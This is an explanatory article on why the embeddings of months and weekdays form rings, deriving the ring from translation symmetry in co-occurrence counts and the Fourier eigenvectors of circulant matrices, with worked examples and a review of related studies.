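# Why words for months and hours lie on circles: translation symmetry in co-occurrence counts and Fourier-mode embeddings

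## Rings of months and how word embeddings come from counts

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called the word's embedding. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In many models, the points for the twelve months lie close to a circle when projected onto a suitable plane, with January between December and February. The days of the week also form a ring, although nobody programmed the order of the months or days into these models.

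One explanation is that the ring comes from the text the models train on. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (ICML 2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues argue that how often two months appear near each other depends on how far apart they are in the year, and that this regularity is enough to produce a circle. Their argument is mathematical and concerns simple word embeddings, building on older results about how such embeddings arise from word counts.

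### Circles inside language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave the observation its best-known form in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They were testing the common assumption that a trained network represents each concept along a single direction in its space. A circle requires two directions, so they looked for such cases using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. A sparse dictionary tends to cover a circle with many similar vectors, because each point then needs only one nearby vector. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped the dictionary vectors by similarity and plotted what each group reconstructed on its own.

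In GPT-2, an early and small language model, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century formed rings in the right order. The groups for weekdays and months also did so in Mistral 7B, a larger model. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the three rings ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a score for two-dimensional structure that does not break down into simpler parts. The rings appeared in the second and third directions of greatest variation. The first direction tracked intensity and set their radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

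Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the rings, with prompts such as "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions right; Mistral 7B got 125 and 31. The researchers then moved the model's state at the month or day word to another position on the circle and replaced the rest of that state with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole state from a different prompt. GPT-2 also has the rings but got only 10 month questions and 8 weekday questions right, so a need to do calendar arithmetic is a poor explanation of its rings.

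Researchers disagree about whether the positions between weekdays on the ring also represent times. In Mistral 7B, the representation of "very early on Monday" was slightly towards Sunday, which Engels and colleagues took as a sign that the ring represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured similar shifts in Llama 3.1 8B and found that they were at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring weekdays are 44 to 60 degrees apart. They describe the weekday ring as seven separate states arranged in a circle. An explanation from word counts only has to account for the arrangement of the seven weekdays or twelve months, so it doesn't depend on how this disagreement is resolved.

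The ring also appears in a far simpler kind of model, which is the best reason to look at counts. Karkada and colleagues built word embeddings from English Wikipedia using only how often pairs of words appear close together, and the months again formed a circle. These embeddings have no layers, do not generate answers to questions, and give each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence it appears in.

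### Counting neighbours

Word embeddings come from counts of word pairs. Each word in a corpus is in turn the centre word, and it forms a pair with every word in its context window, which covers a fixed distance on either side. Karkada and colleagues used a window of 16 words each way and gave nearer words more weight, so an adjacent word counts 16 times as much as one 16 places away. Their corpus had 2.72 billion words, and they kept the 25,000 most frequent word types.

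The co-occurrence probability $P_{ij}$ is the share of all pairs that have word $i$ at the centre and word $j$ as the neighbour. Adding $P_{ij}$ over all neighbours $j$ gives $P_i$, the overall frequency of word $i$. If words fell into text at random, with no regard for each other, $P_{ij}$ would equal the product $P_i P_j$. What matters is the departure from that product, and there are two closely related ways to express it. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio:

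$$\mathrm{PMI}_{ij} = \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

The normalized co-occurrence matrix $M^*$ has as its entries the difference divided by the average:

$$M^*_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

Suppose a corpus yields 10 million word pairs, and "June" and "July" are each the centre word in 10,000 of them, a frequency of 0.001. If words paired at random, we would expect 0.001 × 0.001 × 10 million = 10 pairs of June and July. Suppose the corpus contains 30. The ratio of actual to expected pairs is 3, so the PMI is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. The entry in $M^*$ is the difference between the two counts, 20, divided by their average, also 20, which gives 1.

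| Pair (invented counts) | Pairs found | Pairs expected by chance | PMI | $M^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June with a second "June" nearby | 70 | 10 | 1.95 | 1.50 |
| June and July | 30 | 10 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| June and December | 12 | 10 | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| Two words that avoid each other | 8 | 10 | −0.223 | −0.222 |
| Two words that never meet | 0 | 10 | −∞ | −2 |

PMI and $M^*$ are almost equal near zero, because expanding PMI in powers of $M^*$ gives $M^* + M^{*3}/12 + \dots$, with no squared term. They differ at the extremes, where PMI goes to minus infinity for a pair of words that never occurs together, whereas $M^*$ stays between −2 and 2. This difference matters in practice because most pairs of words in a large vocabulary seldom or never occur together.

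### From a table to points

$M^*$ is a square table with one row and one column per word, and it is symmetric. An eigenvector of such a table is a list of numbers, one per word, that keeps its proportions under multiplication by the table: every entry changes by the same factor, the eigenvalue. A symmetric table is a sum of contributions from its eigenvectors. If $\phi_\mu(i)$ is the entry for word $i$ in eigenvector number $\mu$, scaled to length one, and $\lambda_\mu$ is the eigenvalue, then

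$$M^*_{ij} = \sum_\mu \lambda_\mu\, \phi_\mu(i)\, \phi_\mu(j).$$

This formula gives an embedding in which word $i$ has the coordinate $\sqrt{\lambda_\mu}\,\phi_\mu(i)$ on axis $\mu$. The inner product of the vectors for words $i$ and $j$ (multiply matching coordinates and add up) is then $M^*_{ij}$. Factorizing the table means writing it this way, as inner products of one vector per word. The table of all inner products among a set of vectors is their Gram matrix, so in a full factorization the Gram matrix of the embeddings is $M^*$.

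For June and July alone, the invented values above are 1.5 for each word with itself and 1 for the pair. The matrix of these values has one eigenvector with equal entries and eigenvalue 2.5, and another with opposite entries and eigenvalue 0.5. The recipe places June at (1.118, 0.5) and July at (1.118, −0.5). Their inner product is 1.25 − 0.25 = 1, and each word's inner product with itself is 1.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, matching the original values.

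The first coordinate contains only what the two words share. In plots of months, this shared part is a nuisance because it puts all twelve points far from the origin in the same direction. Mean-centering removes it by subtracting the average of the set from each vector. June and July become (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), leaving only the contrast between them.

Principal component analysis (PCA) then rotates the axes so that the first runs along the direction in which the centred points spread out most, the second along the direction of greatest remaining spread, and so on. These directions are the principal components, and a plot of a ring usually shows two of them. The Gram matrix is enough to draw the plot, because a word's coordinate on each principal component is its entry in an eigenvector of the centred Gram matrix, times the square root of the eigenvalue. Rotating all the points together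 doesn't change their inner products, so the orientation of the embeddings after training doesn't affect the plot.

### Why training arrives at this table

Nobody tells a word-embedding program to compute eigenvectors. Word2vec, the best-known such program, starts from small random vectors and adjusts them little by little. It raises the inner product of words that form a real pair in the corpus and lowers the inner product of words drawn at random. Write $x$ for the inner product of words $i$ and $j$. In the simplest case, with one random pair for each real one, the quantity to minimize for this pair of words is

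$$P_{ij}\log(1+e^{-x}) + P_i P_j \log(1+e^{x}).$$

The first term falls as $x$ grows and the second rises. They balance when $e^x = P_{ij}/(P_iP_j)$, so $x$ equals the PMI. Levy and Goldberg made this calculation in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), connecting word2vec to the much older practice of building word vectors from tables of counts. In their setting, each word has one vector as a centre word and another as a neighbour, and with $k$ random pairs per real pair, the balance point is PMI minus $\log k$.

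The calculation lets every inner product take its own best value, which requires vectors with very many dimensions. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, but embeddings of 200 numbers each provide only 2 million numbers to fit them. Training can therefore only approximate the best values, and the 2014 result does not determine which approximation it reaches. The least-squares fit to the PMI table is a poor guess, because the huge negative entries for words that rarely occur together dominate that fit.

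Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found a way round this by simplifying the training objective first and solving it exactly afterwards. They gave each word a single vector and replaced the two logarithms by their approximations near $x = 0$, up to the squared term. Apart from a constant and an overall factor, the objective for one pair becomes

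$$P_{ij}\left(\tfrac{x^2}{4} - x\right) + P_iP_j\left(\tfrac{x^2}{4} + x\right) = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)\,(x - M^*_{ij})^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The right-hand side follows from completing the square, and it is where the odd-looking definition of $M^*$ comes from. The factor in front still gives common pairs more weight than rare ones. Karkada and colleagues assume a reweighting that makes it equal for all pairs, and they argue that word2vec does roughly this already when it skips very frequent words part of the time. With equal weights the problem is to match $M^*$ by least squares using vectors of length $d$. A classical theorem of linear algebra (Eckart–Young–Mirsky) gives the answer: keep the $d$ largest eigenvalues, provided they are positive, and drop the rest. The coordinate of word $i$ on component $\mu$ is then

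$$w_{i\mu} = \phi_\mu(i)\,\sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|}.$$

The absolute value matters only when the eigenvalue is negative, and a negative eigenvalue can affect the embeddings when each word has two vectors. Levy and Goldberg had already tried splitting the eigenvalues by square roots and found this worked much better in practice, but they had no theoretical reason for it. In the 2025 derivation, the square root follows from the objective.

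Two approximations and an assumption about weights could easily have removed what makes word2vec work, so the comparison with the real program is important. Karkada and colleagues trained on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, with 10,000 word types and 200 dimensions, and scored the embeddings on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what". Accuracy was 68.0% for word2vec, 65.1% for the simplified training, and 66.3% for direct factorization of $M^*$, which requires no training. Direct factorization of the PMI table scored 8.4%, rising to 50.6% when its negative entries were set to zero. The leading components of the word2vec embeddings and the simplified ones also corresponded to similar groups of words. These results are good evidence for treating word2vec embeddings as a factorization of $M^*$ at this scale. Karkada and colleagues did not test GloVe, another widely used method, or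 embeddings of state-of-the-art size.

The same square-root formula appears in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018). They studied a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps, which learns to list the properties of items such as a canary or an oak. They broke the table of correlations between items and properties into independent patterns, each with a strength. After training, an item's coordinate in the hidden layer is its entry in a pattern times the square root of that pattern's strength. The network learns stronger patterns first, in a time roughly proportional to one over the strength. Word embeddings in the 2025 theory grow in the same order, largest eigenvalue first. Saxe and colleagues also trained such a network on artificial data from a periodic lattice, a set of positions that closes on itself, and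 the hidden representations formed a circle. They did not link that result to natural text, which has no labelled properties and where the only regularities are those in how people write.

### The argument in four premises

The 2026 paper supplies that link. The claim is that the months' embeddings, after centering, lie on a circle in calendar order when plotted on their first two principal components. The argument needs four premises.

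1. Embeddings factorize $M^*$. This turns a question about trained vectors into a question about a table of counts. Anyone who can find the eigenvectors of the table can draw the picture without training anything.

2. On the chosen set of words $M^*$ is circulant: each row is the row above shifted one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. For the months this means that the entry for two of them depends only on the number of steps between them round the year, as it does to a good approximation in Wikipedia. The premise settles the shape of the eigenvectors. They are sines and cosines, whatever numbers stand in the row, and a sine and a cosine of equal size trace a circle.

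3. The embedding has enough dimensions, at least as many as $M^*$ has nonzero eigenvalues. $M^*$ covers 25,000 words, and the eigenvectors of the whole table are not those of the small block for the twelve months. With enough dimensions the embeddings reproduce every entry (negative eigenvalues aside), so the Gram matrix of the months is exactly their block of $M^*$, and one can forget the other 24,988 words. With too few, entries go wrong. In the example of June and July, keeping only the larger eigenvalue puts both words at 1.118, and the difference between them is gone. Practical embeddings, with a few hundred dimensions, do not meet this condition. It makes the proof work, but it cannot be the whole reason why real embeddings have rings.

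4. The kernel, the function that gives the entry of $M^*$ for each distance, falls as the distance grows. A circulant table has eigenvectors that complete one wave a year, two waves, three and so on, and the plot shows whichever pair has the largest eigenvalue. If nearby months co-occur most, that is the pair with one wave a year, which puts the months round the circle once and in order. Suppose instead that months half a year apart co-occurred most. The leading pair could then be the one with two waves, and January would land on top of July.

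## Translation symmetry in the counts and how well text obeys it

The circulant table of months follows from an assumption about text that Karkada and colleagues call translation symmetry. Give each word in a set a position $x_i$, so that January is at 1, February at 2 and so on. The assumption is that a single function $\tilde C$ links the co-occurrence probability of every pair to the distance between the two positions:

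$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j\, \tilde C(\mathrm{dist}(x_i, x_j)).$$

$\tilde C$ is the ratio of actual pairs to the pairs expected by chance. Dividing the top and bottom of the definition of $M^*$ by $P_i P_j$ leaves an expression in this ratio alone:

$$M^*_{ij} = \frac{2(\tilde C - 1)}{\tilde C + 1} = C(\mathrm{dist}(x_i, x_j)).$$

The function $C$ is the kernel. If every pair of neighbouring months occurs three times as often as expected by chance, their entries in $M^*$ are all 1. Moving both words by the same number of places (translating them) doesn't change the entry, so January and March have the same entry as February and April, or December and February.

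As that last pair shows, distance has to be measured around the cycle. The cyclic distance between items $i$ and $j$ on a cycle of $n$ is the smaller of $|i-j|$ and $n-|i-j|$. For December and February, these are 10 and 2, so the distance is 2. No two months are more than six steps apart, so seven numbers, one for each distance from 0 to 6, determine the whole table. Without translation symmetry, a symmetric table of twelve words can have 78 different entries.

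A cycle of four shows the pattern more easily. Suppose the kernel is 1.5 at distance 0, 1.0 at distance 1 and 0.2 at distance 2. The table for winter, spring, summer and autumn is then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.0 & 0.2 & 1.0\\ 1.0 & 1.5 & 1.0 & 0.2\\ 0.2 & 1.0 & 1.5 & 1.0\\ 1.0 & 0.2 & 1.0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row is the row above shifted by one place, so the table is circulant. Four consecutive decades, from the 1950s to the 1980s, don't close into a cycle. The 1950s and the 1980s are three steps apart, so the kernel needs a value for distance 3, say −0.3:

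$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.0 & 0.2 & -0.3\\ 1.0 & 1.5 & 1.0 & 0.2\\ 0.2 & 1.0 & 1.5 & 1.0\\ -0.3 & 0.2 & 1.0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every diagonal is still constant, but the diagonals do not wrap around. This is a Toeplitz matrix, the form that translation symmetry takes for a sequence with ends.

### What the symmetry does and does not require

Words can differ in frequency and still have translation symmetry, because $M^*$ divides their frequencies out. Suppose "January" is twice as common as "March", and chance would give 20 pairs of January and February but only 10 of February and March. If the corpus contains 60 and 30 such pairs, both counts are three times the chance level, so both entries of $M^*$ are 1. If it contains 30 of each, the raw counts are equal but the entries are 0.4 and 1. $M^*$ can therefore be circulant when the table of raw counts is not, and vice versa.

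The symmetry also requires more than similarities that follow a cyclic order. In a table where every month has its largest entries with its two calendar neighbours, the January-February entry could be 1.4 and the July-August entry only 0.6. The months might still form a ring in the right order, but the table would not be circulant and the ring would be uneven.

Karkada and colleagues count neighbours on both sides of the centre word, so their table is symmetric. Counts of only the words that follow would not generally be symmetric. Louwerse, Raisig and colleagues (2015) point out in *Time after Time in Words* that phrases in chronological order, such as "before and after", are more common than their reversals. The count for February after January could therefore differ from the count for January after February. If each count depended only on how many months forward the second word is from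 the first, the table would still be circulant, but it would have up to twelve different values instead of seven and would no longer be symmetric. Its eigenvectors would still be Fourier modes, written as complex waves. The eigenvalues would generally be complex too, so multiplying by the table would shift each wave along the cycle as well as scale it. Such a table can't be a Gram matrix, because the inner product of two vectors doesn't depend on their order.

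### Months and years in Wikipedia

Karkada and colleagues checked the assumption on the counts behind their own embeddings. The counts come from the November 2023 dump of English Wikipedia. They dropped articles shorter than 200 words, which left 3.37 million. They counted co-occurrences within a 16-word window, using weights that fall linearly with distance. They report that the results are not very sensitive to the window's size or the weights.

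They took the block of $M^*$ for the twelve months and plotted its entries against the distance between the months, with bars of one standard deviation for the spread across months at the same distance. The block has the striped look of a circulant matrix, and a curve with a single decay length fits the averages closely everywhere except at distance zero. The curve is a periodized exponential. With distances $d$ in months and a decay length of $s$ months, it is

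$$C(d) = \sum_{n=-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-|d+12n|/s}.$$

The sum is there because month names leave out the year. When "January" and "April" occur in the same passage, that April may be three months after the January, nine months before it or fifteen months after it. Each of these gaps contributes to the count. An invented decay length of three months shows how much this matters:

| Distance in months | Single exponential | Periodized exponential |
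|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.037 |
| 1 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| 3 | 0.368 | 0.425 |
| 5 | 0.189 | 0.291 |
| 6 | 0.135 | 0.276 |

At six months, the two ways around the year are equally long, so the value is twice that of a single exponential in cyclic distance. The curve also flattens near six months, where the single exponential would have a sharp corner.

The exponential formula misfits the counts at distance zero, where a month's name occurs near itself, as when one "June" is near another. This does not necessarily break the symmetry, since a kernel may have any value at zero as long as it is the same for all twelve months. Karkada and colleagues argue that the misfit does little harm, because adding a constant to every diagonal entry raises all eigenvalues by that constant and leaves the eigenvectors and their ranking unchanged. But it does change the proportions of the embedding. Eigenvalues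 of 4 and 1 give coordinates in the ratio 2 to 1, and adding 1 to each eigenvalue reduces that ratio to about 1.6 to 1.

Across the whole vocabulary, $M^*$ has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. When each word has two vectors, the Gram matrix of the word vectors is a version of $M^*$ with every negative eigenvalue made positive. A symmetry in $M^*$ would not guarantee the same symmetry in that version, so Karkada and colleagues split $M^*$ into a positive and a negative part and plotted the month block of each, along with the recombined table. All of them show the circulant pattern.

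For years, they fitted a plain exponential without wrapping, because years don't repeat. Some entries of $M^*$ for years are negative, and an exponential is always positive, so they first shifted all the entries by a constant. The shift doesn't affect the plots, because mean-centering removes it. The year counts follow the fitted kernel well, but not perfectly. Wikipedia has so many articles about the two world wars that the war years have unusual co-occurrence counts, and the curve of year embeddings has kinks at those years.

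### Scoring a symmetry by averaging

A plot with error bars leaves open how much of the table the symmetry accounts for. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, put a number on it. They used text8, a much smaller extract of Wikipedia with 17 million words, and the same window and weights. Their method is to build the nearest table that has the symmetry exactly and see how well it predicts the real one. For months, this means averaging each entry over all twelve cyclic shifts, with positions wrapping round from December to January:

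$$\overline{M}_{ij} = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{g=0}^{11} M^*_{i+g,\;j+g}.$$

All entries at the same distance end up with their common average. The score is then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij}(M^*_{ij}-\overline{M}_{ij})^2}{\sum_{ij}(M^*_{ij}-m)^2},$$

where $m$ is the average of the whole table. It is 1 for a perfectly circulant table and close to 0 if distance has no bearing on the entries.

In the season example, suppose the measured entries for neighbouring seasons are 1.2, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.8, those for opposite seasons are 0.3 and 0.1, and the four diagonal entries are all 1.5. Averaging the entries at each separation gives the circulant table above. The squared errors sum to 0.36 and the squared deviations from the overall average sum to 3.83, so $R^2 = 1 - 0.36/3.83 \approx 0.91$.

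For the months in text8, Storan and colleagues found an $R^2$ of 0.87 after removing most uses of "may" as a verb, which left between 2,771 and 3,650 occurrences of each month. Some of the remaining 13% must be counting noise. In a text of this length, two months with 3,000 occurrences each would fall within 16 words of each other only about 17 times by chance, and counts that small fluctuate a good deal. The 2023 dump is about 160 times longer, so computing the same score on it would help separate noise from real departures from symmetry.

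A high $R^2$ can also come from the diagonal. In many tables, the entries that pair a word with itself are much larger than the rest, and averaging groups them together whatever order the words are in. Leaving the diagonal out of the season example lowers its score from 0.91 to 0.83. To check for this effect, one can shuffle the labels many times and see what scores the wrong orders get. Storan and colleagues did this for musical chords. For the names of months, they shuffled the labels when comparing the finished embeddings with the theory, and the true order matched far better than the shuffled ones.

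The chords also show how to choose between rival symmetries. Storan and colleagues counted which of the 24 major and minor chords occur near each other in 371 chorales by Bach. Averaging over transpositions, which move every note by the same interval, gave an $R^2$ of 0.830 with 26 free numbers. Also averaging over inversions, which turn chords upside down and swap major with minor, gave 0.822 with 19 free numbers. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords did as well. Five other proposed patterns scored between 0.435 and 0.699. Imposing more symmetry can never raise $R^2$, and a table with no symmetry imposed always scores 1, so the case for including inversions is that they remove seven free numbers while lowering $R^2$ by only 0.008.

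### Other ways of counting months

The month pattern also appears when co-occurrence is counted over stretches of text much longer than 16 words. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used WikiText-103, another collection of Wikipedia text, and recorded only whether each of 10,000 common words appeared in each stretch of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. This gave about 1.8 million samples, each a list of zeros and ones. They then computed the Pearson correlation between every pair of months, which measures how strongly the presence of one is associated with the presence of the other. January co-occurred more with December and February than with August, and the first two principal components of the month data formed a circle.

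Prieto and colleagues present the correlations as a colour-coded table and describe them as cyclic, but this does not show that they are circulant. Correlation also corrects less for word frequency than $M^*$ does. For words that appear in few samples, it is roughly $\sqrt{P_iP_j}\,(\tilde C - 1)$, where $P_i$ here is the share of samples containing word $i$. Common months would therefore have larger correlations even under perfect translation symmetry.

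All three measurements use Wikipedia. Louwerse and colleagues had used a far larger source, Google's collection of five-word sequences from a trillion words of text. They took the logarithm of how often two months appeared within five words of each other, without normalizing for frequency. They then applied multidimensional scaling, which places words on a map so that the distances match a table as closely as possible. Two dimensions accounted for 99% of the variation. One separated October through March from April through September, and the other correlated at 0.90 with the order from January to December.

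These are roughly the two axes of a ring, but the correlation is too high for an evenly spaced one. For twelve points spaced evenly around a circle, position along any axis has a correlation of at most about 0.8 with their order from first to last. The ring in these counts seems to be partly open between December and January. Lists and date ranges within a single year could cause this, since they run from January towards December and stop, and a five-word window would pick up many of them. The lack of normalization could also contribute.

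### Why text might have the symmetry

Karkada and colleagues expect translation symmetry because no point in the year is special unless some feature strongly distinguishes it. Passages about a tour, a building project or an illness mention months close together, and if such things last about as long whenever they begin, the chance of finding two months together depends mainly on the gap between them. The symmetry can hold even if texts mention December more often than other months, since frequency divides out. A particular bond between two months would disrupt it, for instance if school terms tied September to December more closely than other pairs of months three steps apart. Karkada and colleagues later trace the symmetry to a latent variable, the time of year a text is about, which affects many words besides the months.

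The days of the week are a harder test, because the weekend sets two of them apart. Saturday and Sunday are one step apart, and so are Sunday and Monday, so translation symmetry requires the same entry in $M^*$ for both pairs, even though only the first pair falls within the weekend. People write about different things on different days, which gives a reason to doubt that the entries are equal. *Temporal patterns of happiness and information in a global social network* (2011) compared Twitter posts from Saturdays and Tuesdays between May 2009 and December 2010. Words such as "party" and "fun" were more common in the Saturday posts, and "homework" was less common. If the name of each day tends to appear near the kinds of words people post on that day, "Saturday" and "Sunday" will share more neighbouring words with each other than either does with "Monday".

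Ellis, Wiseman and Jenkins (2015), in *Mental Representations of Weekdays*, found that midweek day names appear less often in web pages and books than the names of other days. This difference in frequency does not by itself count against the symmetry, because $M^*$ corrects for it. Their participants also produced fewer associations for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday than for the other days, which is closer to the kind of difference that would count against the symmetry.

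Direct counts of weekday pairs exist, but they leave the size of the effect uncertain. In the Google data, Louwerse and colleagues again found that two dimensions fitted almost perfectly. One dimension separated Monday to Thursday from Friday to Sunday. Any straight cut through the center of an even ring of seven leaves four consecutive days on one side and three on the other, so this split need not reflect a contrast between workweek and weekend. The other dimension had a correlation of 0.96 with the order from Monday to Sunday, whereas an even ring of seven, like one of twelve, allows at most about 0.8. In these counts, the week is therefore closer to a line with a break between Sunday and Monday than to a closed circle. As with the months, raw counts within five words may exaggerate the break, since phrases such as "Monday to Friday" run in one direction.

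When Prieto and colleagues repeated their analysis with a wider window, using stretches of ten lines or paragraphs from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the principal components of the weekday data formed a closed ring in the right order. The weekday ring that Gupta and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1 8B is also only moderately uneven, with every gap within 9 degrees of even spacing. Nobody appears to have published the kernel of $M^*$ for weekdays or an averaging score like the one for months, although computing them would take little more than the existing code and a list of seven words.

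No one seems to have measured co-occurrence for the hours of the day. Roland and King (2025), in *Exploring Language in Different Daily Time Segments*, say there is little research on how language changes over the day. The symmetry is likely to be weaker for hours than for months. Opening times pair nine in the morning with five in the afternoon, but few texts are likely to pair one in the morning with nine, which are also eight hours apart. The twelve-hour clock also gives two hours of the day the same name, and a word like "three" usually refers to a number rather than an hour.

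The nearest evidence comes from a language model's internal states. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" for 22 clock times and all seven days, and examined the model's state at the day word. Clock time varied mainly along one direction, almost at right angles to the plane of the weekday ring. If the hours had the same cyclic symmetry as the months, one would expect them to spread equally along two directions. But Gupta and colleagues measured the state at the day word, not at the names of the hours, so the result is at most a hint about how those names occur together in text.

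## Why a circulant matrix puts words on circles

All circulant matrices of the same size have the same eigenvectors. These are the Fourier modes, sines and cosines that complete a whole number of waves around the cycle. The counts determine only the eigenvalues, which set the size of each wave in the embedding.

### Multiplying a wave by the table

Number the words on a cycle of $N$ from 0 to $N-1$, so that January is 0 and December is 11. The entry of $M^*$ for words $j$ and $l$ is $C(l-j)$, where $C(d)$ is the kernel for $d$ steps forward and the count starts again at 0 after $N-1$. Choose a whole number $k$ and give word $j$ the complex value

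$$v_j = e^{2\pi i kj/N} = \cos\frac{2\pi kj}{N} + i\,\sin\frac{2\pi kj}{N}.$$

This works like a clock hand that turns $360k/N$ degrees from each word to the next. After $N$ words it has made $k$ full turns and is back where it began. The number $k$ is the frequency of the wave.

Multiplying the table by this list of values gives, at word $j$,

$$(M^*v)_j = \sum_{l} C(l-j)\, e^{2\pi i kl/N} = \sum_{d=0}^{N-1} C(d)\, e^{2\pi i k(j+d)/N} = e^{2\pi i kj/N}\sum_{d=0}^{N-1} C(d)\, e^{2\pi i kd/N}.$$

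The second step counts the other words from $j$ instead of from January by writing $l$ as $j+d$. Some of these positions run past the end of the list. For example, three months after December (11) is position 14, which is March (2). This doesn't change the sum, because a wave with a whole number of turns has the same value at 14 as at 2. The last step takes out the factor that all the terms share. The remaining sum doesn't depend on $j$, so multiplying by the table scales every entry of the wave by the same factor. The wave is therefore an eigenvector, and the sum is its eigenvalue.

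For a symmetric kernel, $C(d) = C(N-d)$. The sines for $d$ steps forward and $d$ steps back then cancel, and the eigenvalue is a real number:

$$\lambda_k = \sum_{d=0}^{N-1} C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{N}.$$

We can check the formula by hand with the four seasons from the previous section, where the kernel is 1.5, 1.0 and 0.2 at distances 0, 1 and 2. For $k=1$, the cosines for winter, spring, summer and autumn are 1, 0, −1 and 0. Multiplying the first row of the table by this list gives 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. The second row gives 1.0 − 1.0 = 0, the third gives 0.2 − 1.5 = −1.3, and the fourth gives 0. The result is the original list times 1.3, which matches the formula.

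Karkada and colleagues use the same substitution in their proof, and it works equally well on grids that wrap round in several directions.

### Why the waves come in pairs

The values of $k$ from 0 to $N-1$ give $N$ different waves, which is as many independent eigenvectors as the table can have. These waves are complex, but embeddings are real. The wave with frequency $N-k$, also written $-k$, is the wave with frequency $k$ turning in the opposite direction. Both have the same eigenvalue, since reversing an angle doesn't change its cosine. Any combination of them is therefore an eigenvector with that eigenvalue, so we can combine them into real vectors. Half their sum is $\cos(2\pi kj/N)$, and wave $k$ minus wave $-k$, divided by $2i$, is $\sin(2\pi kj/N)$.

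The cosine and sine of one frequency are a degenerate pair, meaning they share an eigenvalue, so any mixture of them is also an eigenvector. A program that computes eigenvectors can therefore return the cosine shifted by any angle. This rotates or reflects the ring without changing its shape, so the difference between a published plot with January at the top and another with January at the left has no significance.

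Two waves have no partner. At $k=0$, every word gets the same value. At $k=N/2$, which exists only when $N$ is even, each step is half a turn. Half a turn leads to the same place in either direction, so both directions give the same wave, which alternates between 1 and −1, and the corresponding sine is zero at every word. *The seriation problem in the presence of a double Fiedler value* (2022) proves the same count for a cycle in which each item is linked only to its neighbours, with one unpaired eigenvalue if the number of items is odd and two if it is even. Twelve months therefore have a constant wave, five pairs and an alternating wave, and seven weekdays have a constant wave and three pairs.

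Mean-centering removes only the constant wave. Every other wave adds up to zero over a full cycle, so subtracting the average leaves its coordinates unchanged. Centering is not this simple for sequences that don't form a cycle, such as decades. In the table for the four decades, the row for the 1950s adds up to 2.4 and the row for the 1960s to 3.7, so a constant list is not an eigenvector, and centering changes other eigenvectors as well.

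### The position of each word

The recipe for an embedding multiplies each eigenvector, scaled to length one, by the square root of its eigenvalue. The squares of $\cos(2\pi kj/N)$ over the whole cycle add up to $N/2$, and so do those of the sine, so scaling to length one means multiplying by $\sqrt{2/N}$. In the plane of frequency $k$, word $j$ then has the position

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_k}{N}}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi kj}{N},\ \sin\frac{2\pi kj}{N}\right).$$

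This is Proposition 1 of the 2026 paper by Karkada and colleagues, written for a single cycle. Every word lies $\sqrt{2\lambda_k/N}$ from the centre, because the squares of the cosine and sine of an angle add to 1. Consecutive words are $360k/N$ degrees apart. The embedding has one such circle for each frequency below $N/2$, each in its own plane at right angles to the others. The alternating wave adds a single coordinate, $\pm\sqrt{\lambda_{N/2}/N}$. This has no factor of 2 because the squares of the wave's values add to $N$ instead of $N/2$.

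The seasons form a square whose corners lie on a circle of radius $\sqrt{2 \times 1.3/4} \approx 0.81$. Their alternating wave has an eigenvalue of 1.5 − 1.0 + 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.3, which has no real square root. If the four seasons were the whole vocabulary, embeddings with one vector per word would omit this coordinate, but embeddings with two vectors per word would keep it, so the precise version of the proposition uses $|\lambda_k|$ instead of $\lambda_k$.

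### Twelve months in numbers

For a full example, take the periodized exponential from the previous section and let each extra month halve the contribution. With $q = 1/2$, the infinite sum in that formula reduces to

$$C(d) = \frac{q^d + q^{12-d}}{1-q^{12}}.$$

Its values for distances 0 to 6 are 1.000, 0.501, 0.251, 0.127, 0.066, 0.039 and 0.031. To get $\lambda_2$, multiply them by the cosines of 0°, 60°, 120° and so on, which are 1, ½, −½, −1, −½, ½ and 1. Distances 1 to 5 each occur twice, once in each direction, so

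$$\lambda_2 = 1.000 + 0.501 - 0.251 - 0.254 - 0.066 + 0.039 + 0.031 = 1.000.$$

The other eigenvalues follow in the same way:

| Frequency $k$ | Eigenvalue | Radius | Share of centred variance | Step per month | Separate positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | removed by centering | – | 0° | 1 |
| 1 | 1.953 | 0.571 | 43% | 30° | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.408 | 22% | 60° | 6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.316 | 13% | 90° | 4 |
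| 4 | 0.429 | 0.267 | 10% | 120° | 3 |
| 5 | 0.354 | 0.243 | 8% | 150° | 12 |
| 6 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 4% | 180° | 2 |

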